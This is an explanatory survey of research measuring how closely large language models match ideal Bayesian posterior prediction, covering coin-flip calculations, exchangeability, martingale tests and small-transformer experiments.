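# Measured departures of large language models from ideal Bayesian prediction

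## What it would mean for a language model to predict like an ideal Bayesian

A large language model is a neural network that reads text and assigns a probability to everything that could come next. Some arguments for the safety of these models assume that many different processes could have produced the text so far (a physics lecturer, a bored teenager, a script printing server logs), and that the model continues the text as those processes would, weighting each by how probable it is given that text. Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023), in *Conditioning Predictive Models*, argue that language models could be powerful and safe when used as predictors of the world, but they also warn of potentially fatal problems. The web post *FAQ: What the heck is goal agnosticism?* describes a related ideal, a system that maps inputs to outputs without any preference about the state of the world.

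The posterior-sampler idealization is the assumption that a language model's output is a sample from a Bayesian posterior predictive distribution over possible continuations of its context. A model that met this ideal would write a threatening letter because the letter was a likely continuation, not because of what the letter might achieve. No real network meets the ideal exactly. Measuring how close real networks come requires first knowing which parts of the ideal a network could fail to meet.

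### Tokens, loss and sampling

Language models read and write tokens, which are words, pieces of words and punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. The model takes all the tokens so far, called the context, and outputs a probability for each token in the vocabulary, with the probabilities summing to one. In autoregressive sampling, a program generates text by drawing a token according to these probabilities, appending it to the context and running the model again.

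Pretraining adjusts the network's weights to lower its cross-entropy loss. The loss on each token of the training text is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave it. A token given probability 0.5 adds 0.69 nats (the unit for natural logarithms) to the loss, and one given probability 0.01 adds 4.6. If the training text follows a distribution P and the model's distribution is Q, the expected loss is the entropy of P, which no model can reduce, plus the KL divergence of Q from P, which is zero only when the two are the same. Aswadi, Ma and Wei (2026) state in *What does a Bayes-filtered transformer believe?* that reaching zero would take unlimited data, enough network capacity and perfect optimization. Actual training has none of these. The divergence is also an average over P, so a model can be badly wrong in rare contexts while barely raising its loss.

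### The posterior predictive distribution

Bayes' rule enters through the way the training text arises. Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, model each document as the result of two steps: nature draws a hidden concept from a prior, and the concept then fixes the probabilities with which tokens follow one another. "Source" will do as a general word for the hidden thing. The probability of a whole text is then a mixture:

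P(text) = Σ over sources of P(source) × P(text | source)

Ortega, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies*, get the next-token prediction from this by conditioning. The probability of the next token is the probability of the context with that token attached, divided by the probability of the context alone:

P(next | context) = Σ over sources of P(source) × P(context | source) × P(next | source, context) / P(context)

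By Bayes' rule, P(source) × P(context | source) / P(context) is just P(source | context), the posterior probability of the source. Substituting it leaves

P(next | context) = Σ over sources of P(next | source, context) × P(source | context)

which is the posterior predictive distribution. It looks like a fixed average, but as Ortega and colleagues point out it adapts, because the weights move with every token. A source that gave the context a low probability loses weight to sources that expected it.

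Xie and colleagues use this to explain in-context learning, a model's ability to pick up a task from examples in its prompt without any change to its parameters. Their example prompt states that Albert Einstein was German and Mahatma Gandhi was Indian, then breaks off after "Marie Curie was". The two completed statements raise the probability of sources that follow a name with a nationality relative to sources that follow it with, for instance, an occupation, so "Polish" becomes the most probable continuation. On this account, the examples only shift probability among sources that pretraining had already covered.

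Not knowing the source adds little to the mixture's total log loss. The mixture includes the true source's probability for the text, multiplied by that source's prior probability, so its total log loss can exceed that of a predictor that knew the source from the start by at most the negative logarithm of that prior. For a source with a prior of one in a thousand, the excess is at most about 10 bits, however long the text is.

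All of this concerns prediction. The idealization is about sampling, and there are two ways to sample from a mixture. One is to draw a source from the posterior once, then write the whole continuation as that source would. The other is what language models do, drawing each token from the posterior predictive distribution and then updating on it. The two give the same distribution over continuations. Token by token, the probability of continuing with a and then b is

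P(context, a) / P(context) × P(context, a, b) / P(context, a)

The middle terms cancel and leave P(context, a, b) / P(context), which is the probability that a source would write a and then b, averaged over sources using their posterior weights given the context. This works because the predictor updates those weights after each token. Once a continuation begins in the lecturer's voice, the lecturer's weight rises and the teenager's tends to fall close to zero.

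Sampling from the posterior is the right way to continue a document that a single source is writing, but it can be a bad way to act when the source knew something that the model does not. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch et al., 2021) gives the example of an expert who knows which of two boxes holds a prize and opens that one. A model trained on recordings of the expert, without access to what the expert knew, correctly predicts each box with probability 1/2. If the model then makes the choice itself and samples "box 1", that token joins the context and counts as evidence that a well-informed expert chose box 1. The model therefore predicts a prize with probability 1, when the correct probability is still 1/2. The paper proposes treating the model's own choices as interventions, which carry no evidence about what the expert knew.

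### Seven heads in ten flips

The ideal Bayesian prediction can be calculated exactly for a coin. Before any flips, the coin's chance of heads, θ, is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1, and each value of θ is a source. Ten flips then give seven heads. Averaged over all values of θ, the probability of one particular sequence with seven heads and three tails is 1/1320, and the probability of that same sequence followed by another head is 1/1980. Dividing the second number by the first gives 2/3, the posterior predictive probability of heads on flip eleven. Laplace found the general rule in the eighteenth century, which is to divide the number of heads plus one by the number of flips plus two. Here that gives 8/12, or 2/3.

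Next, let the predictor generate flip eleven itself. With probability 2/3 it draws heads, and its prediction for flip twelve rises to 9/13. With probability 1/3 it draws tails, and the prediction falls to 8/13. On average,

2/3 × 9/13 + 1/3 × 8/13 = 26/39 = 2/3

so the prediction has not moved. This is the martingale property: predictions do not shift on average when the model conditions on observations that it generated itself. Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, who built tests of language models on it, define it as a requirement that the model give the same probabilities for the next observation as for any later one. The intuition is that a predictor cannot learn about a coin by imagining flips. Suppose a faulty predictor reacted too strongly to its own heads and went to 3/4 instead of 9/13. Its average prediction for flip twelve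 would be about 0.705, and it would have talked itself into a more biased coin with no new data.

The two ways of sampling also agree for the coin. When flips are sampled token by token, the chance that the next two are both heads is 2/3 × 9/13 = 6/13, or about 0.46. Drawing θ from the posterior first and then flipping that coin twice also gives 6/13. Flipping a coin with θ fixed at 2/3 gives 4/9, about 0.44, because the first flip doesn't change the prediction for the second. The difference grows over longer continuations. Each run of the Bayesian predictor settles on its own long-run share of heads, and across many runs these shares follow the posterior over θ, with a mean of 2/3 and a standard deviation of 0.13. Aswadi and colleagues use this to infer which posterior a trained network has implicitly adopted.

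A single next-token prediction therefore can't show how much of the uncertainty more data would remove. Cai, Namkoong and colleagues (2024), in *Active Exploration via Autoregressive Generation of Missing Data*, compare a fair coin with a coin that always lands on the same side, though nobody knows which. The predicted probability of heads on the next flip is 1/2 for both coins. Seeing that flip removes all uncertainty about later flips of the fixed coin, but later flips of the fair coin remain just as uncertain.

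### Exchangeability and de Finetti's theorem

The calculation did not use the order of the ten flips. Every sequence with seven heads and three tails has probability 1/1320, and *Martingale Posterior Predictive Coherence* (2026) notes that for coin flips in general, the posterior depends on the data only through the number of flips and the number of heads. A sequence is exchangeable if it has the same probability in any order. Ordinary prose is not exchangeable, because reordering "dog bites man" to "man bites dog" changes its probability, but a list of worked examples in a prompt often should be treated as exchangeable, and so should the patients in a clinical trial.

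De Finetti's theorem gives the converse. If an endless sequence of observations is exchangeable, then there is a hidden source, with a prior over it, such that the observations are independent draws once the source is fixed. Anyone whose predictions ignore order in this way is therefore predicting like a Bayesian with some prior, even if they never wrote one down. This makes order useful to test, because a tester can shuffle a prompt without knowing the model's prior. *Elicitation without Backpropagation* (2026) states that the theorem applies to a transformer, the kind of network behind current language models, only if the distribution over sequences that the network defines is exchangeable. The theorem also requires the sequence to be endless. If two balls are drawn without replacement from an urn with one red and one black ball, the two possible orders are equally likely, but no mixture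 of independent draws can rule out both two reds and two blacks while still allowing one of each.

Exchangeability implies the martingale property, but the martingale property does not imply exchangeability. For example, a predictor could start with a 1/2 probability of heads and move a tenth of the way towards 1 after each head and towards 0 after each tail. When it generates its own flips, its prediction stays the same on average. But its probability of heads is 0.495 after heads then tails and 0.505 after tails then heads, so its predictions depend on the order of the flips. A model can therefore pass a martingale test without predicting from a mixture of coins.

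### What cannot fail

A language model's architecture guarantees one kind of coherence. The product of the model's next-token probabilities along a string is a probability for that string, and Aswadi and colleagues cite the theorem that these products define exactly one joint distribution over sequences. Every conditional probability is then a ratio of string probabilities. Bayes' rule follows from the definition of these ratios, so it cannot fail for events like "the twelfth token is H" or "the reply contains the word yes".

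Unless we restrict what the sources can be, the claim that a language model samples from a posterior is true of every language model and therefore uninformative. For example, suppose a predictor gives heads probability 2/3 on odd-numbered flips and 1/10 on even-numbered ones, regardless of earlier outcomes. This predictor obeys Bayes' rule, and it can also be described as a posterior sampler. If we posit a single source that behaves exactly like the predictor and give it prior probability 1, the mixture formula returns the predictor.

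The predictor that drifted to 0.705 also meets this standard. Before flip eleven, its joint distribution gives heads on flip twelve a probability of 0.705, and averaging its predictions for flip twelve over the possible outcomes of flip eleven must give the same value. The predictor is wrong to treat flip twelve differently from flip eleven, but only because both are flips of the same coin.

Changing the sampling rule also preserves the guarantee, but it can move the predictions away from those of the ideal Bayesian. Software that runs language models often applies a "temperature" to the probabilities before drawing a token. A temperature of one half squares the probabilities and rescales them to sum to one, which turns the coin's 2/3 into 4/5. The output still follows a single joint distribution over strings, but its predictions no longer match the posterior predictive distribution for a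 coin with a uniform prior.

### What to measure against

Any informative test must therefore use a standard from outside the string probabilities. Researchers can choose from four main ones, and a model can do well on one and badly on another.

An invariance is the easiest property to test. If a task's design makes order irrelevant, a tester can shuffle the examples or run a martingale check without knowing the right answer. Exact invariance is hard for a transformer to achieve because its input includes positional information. *LLMs are Bayesian, In Expectation, Not in Realization* (2025) accepts that failures of exchangeability refute exact equivalence with a posterior predictive distribution, and proposes measuring the size of those failures in KL divergence instead. The coin example shows why the size matters. Predicting the raw frequency of 7/10 instead of the ideal 2/3 would add 0.0026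 nats of expected loss on the next flip, while ignoring the data and predicting 1/2 would add 0.057 nats, more than twenty times as much.

Sameness of meaning is a looser standard. "Seven of the ten flips were heads" and a written-out list of the same ten flips should lead to the same prediction, and the stated probabilities of heads and tails should add up to one. A joint distribution over strings need not meet either requirement. A human has to judge whether two prompts mean the same thing, and that judgement can be wrong because spelling, layout and even the order of a list are evidence about who wrote a text. An ideal Bayesian predictor would therefore sometimes change its answer when only the wording changed.

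A tester who knows the sources and the prior can compute the exact posterior prediction, such as 8/12 for the coin. This is possible only in artificial tasks, since nobody can write down the sources of internet text. Even in such tasks, a pretrained model that is shown ten flips need not use a uniform prior. Real coins are mostly close to fair, and a model whose prior was equivalent to two hundred earlier flips, half of them heads, would predict about 0.51 and still be an ideal Bayesian. The choice of prior matters less in longer sequences, because the data outweigh any reasonable prior.

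Finally, one can compare a model's probabilities with frequencies in the world. If a model assigns 70% to each of many claims, about 70% of them should turn out to be true. This standard does not depend on how the model arrived at its probabilities.

### Coherence, calibration and accuracy

Coherence, calibration and accuracy are different standards. Probabilities are coherent if they obey the probability axioms and Bayes' rule, whether or not they match the world. They are calibrated if they match observed frequencies; for example, 70% of the claims given a probability of 70% are true. Accuracy, in the simplest sense, is how often the answer with the highest probability is right. *From Drift to Coherence* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) separates coherence from the other two by testing whether a model's successive answers to one question are consistent with each other, leaving aside whether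 they match an external truth.

A predictor can be coherent and still be miscalibrated and no better than chance. Suppose every coin is fair, and the predictor with the uniform prior sees seven heads in ten flips. It follows Bayes' rule exactly and assigns 2/3 to heads and 1/3 to tails. But heads comes up in only half of the cases where it assigns heads 2/3, so it is miscalibrated, and the side it favours comes up no more often than the other. A Bayesian predictor is guaranteed to be calibrated only when its prior matches the actual distribution of coin biases.

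A predictor can be calibrated without being coherent, though the example is a little more contrived. Suppose half the coins are red and land heads 60% of the time, and the other half are blue and land heads 40% of the time. The predictor takes colour into account when asked about heads but ignores it when asked about tails. It gives a red coin a 60% chance of heads and a 50% chance of tails, which sum to 110%, and it gives a blue coin 40% and 50%, which sum to 90%. It is still perfectly calibrated, because the claims it gives 60% come true 60% of the time, those it gives 40% come true 40% of the time, and those it gives 50% come true half the time across both colours. The side it favours wins only 60% of the flips.

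A predictor can be accurate even when its probabilities are inconsistent and don't match the actual frequencies. For example, a predictor might assign 70% to heads and 50% to tails for coins that land heads 95% of the time. These probabilities add up to 120%, and neither matches the actual frequency, but choosing the side with the higher probability is still right 95% of the time.

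## Theory and small models trained from scratch

The case for the idealization starts from the training loss. Take one context c, and suppose that token y follows it with probability p(y | c) in the training distribution, while the model gives it probability q(y | c). The expected loss in that context splits into two sums over y:

−Σ p(y | c) log q(y | c) = −Σ p(y | c) log p(y | c) + Σ p(y | c) log [p(y | c) / q(y | c)]

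The first sum on the right is the entropy and the second is the KL divergence, which is zero when q equals p. For the coin with seven heads in ten flips, predicting 7/10 gives an expected loss of 0.6391 nats. Of this, 0.6365 is entropy and 0.0026 is divergence from the ideal prediction of 2/3.

The total loss averages this over contexts, so a model minimizes it by matching p(y | c) in every context that can occur. The connection to Bayes' rule comes only from the data. If each text comes from a source drawn from a prior, then p(y | c) is the posterior predictive distribution, and a network can learn it without being given the sources or the prior. For example, suppose the training set records eleven flips of each of millions of coins, with biases spread evenly between 0 and 1. Of the sequences that start with seven heads in ten flips, about two thirds continue with heads. A network that learns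 this frequency gives the Bayesian answer, whether or not it computes a posterior over biases.

Müller, Hollmann and colleagues (2021), in *Transformers Can Do Bayesian Inference*, prove that a loss of this kind equals the expected KL divergence from the exact posterior predictive distribution, plus a constant. They also prove that the minimizer matches this distribution if some setting of the network's weights can produce it. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) similarly requires a class of models rich enough to approximate the Bayesian predictor. Agarwal, Dalal and Misra (2025), in *The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention*, give the same result for the minimizer and point out that it holds for any architecture. The result identifies the best possible function but does not establish whether a particular network can represent or learn it.

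### Hidden concepts and unnatural prompts

In the theory of in-context learning from Xie and colleagues, a prompt made of worked examples comes from a different distribution than the training text, a difficulty missing from the loss argument. Each concept in their model fixes the transition probabilities of a hidden Markov model, which generates text by moving between hidden states and emitting a token from each. A biography might typically move from a name to a nationality to an occupation. The prompt instead goes from a name to a nationality and then to another name, and the step from "German" to "Mahatma Gandhi" is improbable in any biography. Because of this mismatch, the usual theorems about posteriors converging on the truth do not apply.

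The proof compares each wrong concept with the one that generated the prompt. After n examples, the likelihood of the wrong concept relative to the right one is exp(n × r), where r is the average log-likelihood ratio per example. If r converges to a negative value, the wrong concept's posterior weight shrinks exponentially. Tokens within an example lower r whenever the two concepts predict them differently. The unnatural joins between examples can raise r, but only by a bounded amount per example. If each example supplied 3 nats of evidence against a wrong concept and each join offset at most 2 of them, ten examples would cut that concept's relative weight by a factor of at least e¹⁰, or about 22,000.

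Xie and colleagues call a concept distinguishable if, for every alternative concept, the evidence in each example exceeds the error from the joins between examples. They prove that the model's most probable answer then converges to the most probable answer under the prompt's concept as the number of examples grows. Longer examples help because they contain more evidence per join. When some concepts are too similar to tell apart, another theorem bounds the extra error by an amount roughly inversely proportional to the length of each example.

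The proof assumes that the prompt's concept is among those in pretraining and gives some probability to every transition between hidden states. It also assumes that the separator between examples, such as a line break, does not strongly favour one concept over another, and that each example begins much as text does after a separator in the training data.

The theorems' most important assumption is that the language model fits the pretraining distribution exactly. They therefore describe what an ideal Bayesian predictor would do with a prompt, without showing that a trained network is one. They also concern only which answer is ranked first, not its probability.

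Xie and colleagues then trained networks on a synthetic dataset of about 10 million tokens, generated from five concepts. Accuracy rose with the number and length of the examples in the prompt, as the theory predicts. In-context learning failed when the pretraining data contained only one concept. It also failed when the prompts came from five concepts outside the pretraining family, which a Bayesian predictor could not infer either, because they lie outside its prior.

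Validation loss poorly predicted how well the networks used their prompts. In one setting, a 16-layer transformer had a validation loss of 1.33 and an in-context accuracy of 85%. An LSTM, an older kind of network that carries a fixed-size memory through the text, had a slightly worse loss of 1.35 but an accuracy of 96%.

### Networks trained on a known prior

Müller and colleagues turned the loss argument into a method. A program repeatedly draws a new function from a chosen prior, generates data points from it and hides some of their labels. A transformer learns to predict the hidden labels from the remaining points. The researchers left out positional information, so the order of the data points could not affect the prediction.

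One test used Gaussian processes, which are priors over curves with a known formula for the exact prediction. The network's means and confidence intervals were nearly identical to the exact ones in the plotted examples. Its loss came very close to the optimum on datasets of up to 2,000 points, and closer still with more training. A second test used a prior with unknown smoothness and scale, for which no exact formula exists. Lower loss still indicates a better approximation there, because loss differs from the KL divergence between the exact and approximate predictions only by a constant. The network came closer to the exact prediction than two standard approximation methods did, and ran more than 200 times faster than either.

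Agarwal and colleagues measured the remaining error in what they call Bayesian wind tunnels, which are artificial tasks with a computable posterior and far too many possible sources to memorize. In one task, each sequence reveals, pair by pair, a new one-to-one mapping of 20 symbols, drawn from about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ possible mappings. The exact prediction gives equal probability to every output not yet used, so after ten pairs each of the ten remaining outputs gets 1/10. The entropy of the predictions made by a transformer with 2.67 million parameters differed from the exact entropy by 0.003 bits on average. The KL divergence of its predictions from the exact prediction on new inputs was 0.0008 nats.

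A second task used hidden Markov models with five states. The error was 0.000075 bits on 20-step sequences, the length used in training, but grew to 0.0125 bits at 30 steps and 0.029 bits at 50. On linear regression, which involves continuous quantities, the KL divergence was larger, at 0.034 nats. A network of similar size without attention, the mechanism transformers use to look up earlier tokens, did about six times worse.

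Some of these figures should be treated with caution. The paper also reports an error of 0.049 bits on the hidden Markov task for a transformer of almost the same size, about 650 times the headline figure. It explains that the more accurate network was the one optimized for the task. The reported distances for that task also conflict. The paper gives an average total variation distance (the largest difference in probability that two distributions give to any event) of 0.018, but the reported KL divergence of 0.00011 nats limits that average to about 0.007.

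Even if the smallest error figures are correct, these tasks test only part of what the idealization requires. In the hidden Markov task, a header gives the network the transition and emission probabilities, so it has to track the hidden state but not infer which model generated the sequence. In the mapping task, the network only has to rule out outputs already used. Agarwal and colleagues limit their claim to tracking and elimination, and exclude the general problem of choosing between kinds of source. A language model has to solve that problem when it weighs whether a text comes from a physics lecturer or a script printing server logs.

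*Universal priors* (2026) found that a transformer came very close to the exact Bayesian estimator when the data could come from one of two, five or ten candidate priors. On regression tasks, *Dual Operating Modes of In-Context Learning* (2024) found that transformers approximated the Bayesian prediction less well as the numbers of dimensions and mixture components increased.

### Choosing between kinds of source

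Dalal, Misra and Parekh (2026), in *Bayesian Wind Tunnels for Model Selection*, tested the missing ability directly. In their main task, half of the sequences come from a rotation, which adds a fixed number to each input and wraps around after 15. The other half come from an arbitrary one-to-one mapping of the 16 symbols. There are 16 rotations and about 2 × 10¹³ mappings, so an arbitrary mapping rarely looks like a rotation. Two input-output pairs that fit the same rotation raise the probability of a rotation from 50% to 94%, and a third raises it to 99.5%.

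A transformer with 2.8 million parameters learned to do this when the symbols were ordinary integers. The researchers then relabelled the symbols at random in every sequence and gave their order in a header. An ideal Bayesian predictor would make the same predictions, just with the new labels. The network learned only to rule out outputs already used. After three pairs that fit a rotation, this rule still spreads probability over the 13 unused outputs, while the ideal predictor is almost certain of one.

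| Task | Average entropy error (bits) |
|---|---|
| Rotations, integer tokens | 0.12 |
| Rotations, new labels in every sequence | 1.28 |
| The same, with 112 times as many parameters | 1.17 |
| Rotations, one fixed relabelling | 0.009 |
| Mappings that pair up symbols, new labels in every sequence | 0.009 |
| Mappings of the form ax + b, integer tokens | 1.11 |

A shortage of data is unlikely to explain these results from Dalal and colleagues, since the program generated new sequences throughout training. Giving the network the parameters in a header did not help either. A network trained only to decode the header reached 100% accuracy, but one trained to decode it and then do the addition reached 18.6%, so the difficulty lay in combining the two steps. The network succeeded on mappings that swap symbols in pairs, because it can recognize them by matching tokens, without arithmetic. The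 failure on ax + b is less conclusive, because the researchers did not try the longer training or the gradual introduction of harder cases that they used for rotations.

The relabelled network's failure would be easy to miss without the exact answer for comparison. Crossing off used outputs is the correct Bayesian prediction under a prior that doesn't treat rotations as a separate class. The rule also ignores the order of the pairs, so shuffling them would not expose the failure.

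### Departing from the training prior

A network can also depart from the Bayesian prediction in a way that makes it more useful. In *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023) trained transformers on a fixed list of regression tasks drawn from a Gaussian distribution. Each task was a vector of eight weights, and each prompt contained up to 16 new, noisy examples of one task. The loss was squared error, whose exact minimizer is the mean of the posterior predictive distribution.

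They compared the networks with two Bayesian predictors. One had a prior over only the listed tasks, so it had the lowest possible training loss. The other was ridge regression, which here is the Bayesian predictor with a Gaussian prior over all possible tasks.

With up to about 64 tasks, the network matched the predictor restricted to its list of training tasks and did badly on new tasks. With more tasks, it moved towards ridge regression. Training on more sequences per task brought the network closer to the restricted predictor below a threshold somewhere between 16,384 and 32,768 tasks, and closer to ridge regression above it, even though the restricted predictor would have had a lower training loss.

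Raventós and colleagues tested whether too little training could explain the result. They trained smaller networks, which had a lower threshold, for four times as long, and the threshold remained, though they note that even this was a finite amount of training. They also tested whether the networks might have remembered the listed tasks imprecisely, by blurring each task in the restricted predictor's prior. Even with the amount of blur that worked best on new tasks, the predictor did worse than the network.

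In the paper's title, "non-Bayesian" means departing from the ideal Bayesian predictor whose prior is the training list. Above the threshold, the network's predictions were close to those of an ideal Bayesian with a broader prior. This still undermines part of the idealization, because someone who knew the exact training distribution and assumed the network had minimized its loss would have predicted the wrong behaviour. *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026) found a similar pattern in sequences whose next state depends only on the current one. Across training runs, four Bayesian predictors with different priors and different sequence statistics as evidence described the networks' behaviour well.

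Training can also leave a network with a prior that is wrong for its later use. *Is a Description Worth a Thousand Demonstrations?* (2026) trained transformers on regression prompts that included a description of the task, which was relevant 90% of the time. The networks gave these descriptions a weight of about 0.88, and kept that weight in tests where every description was relevant. In those tests, a description was worth only 60% as many examples to the networks as it would have been to a predictor that knew every description was relevant. An ideal Bayesian predictor with the training prior would have made almost the same mistake, because nothing in the description showed that its reliability had changed.

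### The gap for a model trained on web text

The average KL divergence between a trained model and the ideal predictor can be split into three parts:

- The capacity gap is the extra loss of the best predictor that the architecture can represent, compared with the ideal.
- The data gap is the extra loss, on new text, of the network that best fits the training text, compared with that best predictor.
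- The optimization gap is the difference in loss on new text between the network that training actually produces and the one that best fits the training text.

The capacity gap is zero only if the network can represent the exact posterior predictive distribution. In the mapping task, this requires ruling out symbols that have already been used, but for web text it could require simulating an expert's reasoning or averaging over very many possible authors. The loss decomposition does not guarantee that a network can do this with the fixed amount of computation it performs per token.

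The data gap arises because many long contexts appear only once in any corpus. A model with enough capacity that fully minimized the loss on that corpus would give probability 1 to the token that followed each of these contexts, and would be useless on new text. A language model therefore has to generalize, and the loss on the corpus alone does not determine how. The fixed list of regression tasks poses the same problem on a smaller scale, with tasks in place of documents.

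The optimization gap can be positive or negative. It is probably positive in the failure on relabelled rotations, since training could find each part of the solution separately but did not find the whole. The gap is negative when stopping training before it reaches the best fit to the training text improves predictions on new text. Theorists have begun to bound the total gap. *Can pretrained Transformers deliver semiparametrically efficient inference?* (2026) cites one such bound, by Wakayama and Suzuki, for in-context learning in transformers.

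For natural language, the loss alone doesn't reveal a model's total gap from ideal prediction, because the entropy of the text is unknown. If a model's loss is 2 nats per token, the gap is 0.1 nats if the entropy is 1.9, but 0.5 if the entropy is 1.5. In the artificial tasks, researchers know the entropy because they wrote the program that generates the data. *Learning Source Structure* (2026) therefore uses the Bayesian predictor as a reference for testing a trained network, without assuming that the network matches it.

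The small experiments show that transformers can come very close to the ideal when the prior is known, new data is plentiful and training can find the required calculation. They do not establish that a general model trained on web text has come equally close. Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, also distinguish transformers trained for Bayesian inference from general language models. They found that general models usually violated Bayes' rule when updating their stated beliefs, although reasoning and the ability to run code greatly reduced the errors.

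Dalal and colleagues also gave the task with paired symbols to five commercial models released in 2024 and 2025. The models' entropy errors ranged from 0.55 to 1.07 bits, compared with 0.011 bits for the researchers' own small transformer on the same integer tokens. They take the comparison to show only the direction of the difference, not its size, because they had to estimate the commercial models' probabilities from partial data. The prompts also omitted the prior used for the exact answers, a 50% chance that the function paired up symbols, and described the function only as a one-to-one mapping. In one of the paper's examples, three observations raise that probability from 50% to 95%. An ideal Bayesian that started at 1% would reach only about 15% on the same evidence, and the test would count the difference as an error.

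## Martingale tests on sequences with a known source

In a martingale test, the tester shows a model some coin flips, lets it generate more, and checks whether its predictions shift on average. The tester doesn't need to know the model's prior.

Falck and colleagues use the example of a drug trial to show why drift in a model's predictions matters in practice. A drug company is halfway through a trial with 100 patients and has a language model generate the missing 50 before deciding whether to continue. If the model's predictions drift as it generates patients, the estimated benefit of the drug depends on how many patients it generates. Their tests date from 2024 and cover models released between 2020 and 2023, so the results are mainly of historical interest, though later work builds on them.

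### The three statistics

Each test begins with n observed data points. The model then generates m more, one at a time, to form a path. The researchers repeat this many times (200 for coins) to average out random variation, then compute three statistics from the paths.

The drift of the mean is the average of the first half of the path minus the average of the second half. If a path of 50 flips has 14 heads in its first 25 and 16 in its last 25, the drift is −2/25, or −0.08. Over many paths, the drift should average zero.

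The lagged-product statistic codes heads as 1 and tails as 0, and compares the product of neighbouring flips with the product of flips k places apart. For an ideal Bayesian predictor of a coin, both products average to the probability that two flips are both heads. After seven heads in ten flips, this is 6/13, however far apart the two flips are. Small errors matter because the average products also depend on the predictor's uncertainty about the coin's bias. Subtracting the square of the mean, 4/9, from 6/13 leaves 0.017, which is the variance of the posterior over the bias. If the average products were 0.017 too low, the flips would look like those of a predictor with no uncertainty about the bias.

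Each path gives an estimate of the coin's bias, and the spread statistic is the interquartile range of these estimates, the width of their middle half. A Bayesian's spread shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of observations, so four times as much observed data should halve it.

The researchers ran the same procedure on a reference Bayesian predictor with a uniform prior on the coin's bias. They generated 300 sets of reference paths, and a model failed if its drift or lagged product fell outside the middle 95% of the reference values. With 50 observed flips, replacing the uniform prior with one that strongly favoured tails moved these limits by only about 0.0001.

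Some of these choices favoured the models. Falck and colleagues discarded outlying paths, and they kept most paths short because small failures add up. A model with a 1% chance per flip of departing from the task would depart from it on 63% of 100-flip paths. The researchers also shuffled the observed data before generating each path, so that the result would not depend on a single ordering.

### Coins, numbers and patients

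In the coin task, Falck and colleagues told each model that the tosses were independent and came from a coin of unknown bias, then listed the tosses as ones and zeros. The true probability of a one was 0.3, 0.5 or 0.7. The prompt contained 20, 50 or 100 tosses, and the model generated either half or twice as many. They tested Llama 2 7B, Mistral 7B, a small and a large version of GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and, in fewer settings, GPT-4.

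On short paths, the models mostly passed. GPT-4 was the main exception, failing at 0.3 and 0.5 after observing 50 flips and generating 25. The small GPT-3 also did badly, which suggests that the task requires some in-context learning. The models failed more often when they generated 100 flips from the same 50. In a further check, the open models observed 100 flips and generated 1,000, and the share of ones kept rising along the path.

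The second task used draws from a Gaussian distribution with a variance of 1, written to one decimal place. It is harder than the coin task because each number takes several tokens. With a mean of −1, 100 observed numbers and 50 generated ones, every model except GPT-3.5 clearly failed the martingale test. With a mean of 0, models often passed on short paths. Even GPT-3.5 did not behave like the reference predictor. The numbers it generated had a variance of only 0.71, whereas a Bayesian who knows the draws have a variance of 1 must predict with a variance above 1, because uncertainty about the mean adds to it.

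The third task described the data in words. Each record stated whether a patient had a fever and whether the patient had a new disease. The probability of disease was 30% without a fever and 70% with one, so each of the two groups behaved like a biased coin. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 both deviated from the reference predictor.

The researchers measured the spread statistic using a fair coin and short paths, a setting where the models had roughly passed the other tests. The spread shrank too slowly in Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 as the number of observed flips grew. GPT-3.5 also had too little spread after only a few flips. The large GPT-3 and Mistral came closer to the Bayesian rate but did not match it.

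An unusual prior can't easily explain GPT-3.5's results. A prior concentrated near the true bias could explain too little spread after a few flips, but it would also keep the spread small after many flips. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were the only instruction-tuned models in the study, and they generally did worst, so Falck and colleagues suspect that instruction tuning contributed.

The reference interval narrows as the number of paths grows, so with enough paths even a tiny drift fails the test. A failure does not show how large the error is. Falck and colleagues therefore also worked out how much error they would accept. For the lagged products, the error has to shrink faster than 1/n, because the posterior variance that the products encode shrinks as 1/n.

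### Positional encodings

Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization*, reply that exact order invariance is the wrong standard for a transformer. Attention alone treats its inputs as an unordered set, so designers add positional encodings, which are numbers that mark each token's position. A model needs these encodings to process prose, but they also give it different inputs for two orderings of the same coin flips. Chlon and colleagues argue that a fair test should judge the average prediction over orderings.

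One version of the paper derives a bound on the effect of order. It assumes that order influences the log odds of the next flip only through one summary, the sum of the encodings at the positions of the heads, divided by n. Shuffling scatters the S heads at random over the n positions, and the variance of the summary then follows from the standard formula for sampling without replacement. Let Δ be the typical effect of shuffling on the expected log probability of the next flip. The bound is

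Δ ≤ L × σ × √(S(n − S) / (n²(n − 1))) ≤ L × σ / (2√(n − 1))

where σ measures how much the encodings differ between positions, and L measures how strongly the log odds respond to the summary. Between 10 and 50 flips, the bound falls by a factor of 2.3. Chlon and colleagues do not expect it to predict the size of order effects in large pretrained models, where content and position can interact in more complicated ways.

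The experiments on GPT-4o mini measured a proxy for Δ, which fell from 0.74 at 10 flips to 0.26 at 50. The proxy isn't zero even for an ideal predictor. A Bayesian with a uniform prior would score about 0.11 at 10 flips and 0.02 at 50. That Bayesian ignores order, so the proxy must also measure something besides the effect of order. The model's gap was about seven times the Bayesian's at 10 flips and about thirteen times at 50, so it did worse on longer sequences relative to this baseline, and the drop alone doesn't establish convergence on an ideal predictor. Position also played some part, because adding neutral text of different lengths before the flips changed the measured gap by up to about 0.2.

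Chlon and colleagues trained five small transformers on simulated coin flips to isolate the cause. The networks differed only in their positional encodings, and one had none. Shuffling 20 flips had essentially no effect on the predictions of the network without encodings, as its design guarantees. In the other four, the standard deviation of the prediction across orderings ranged from 0.0001 to 0.002.

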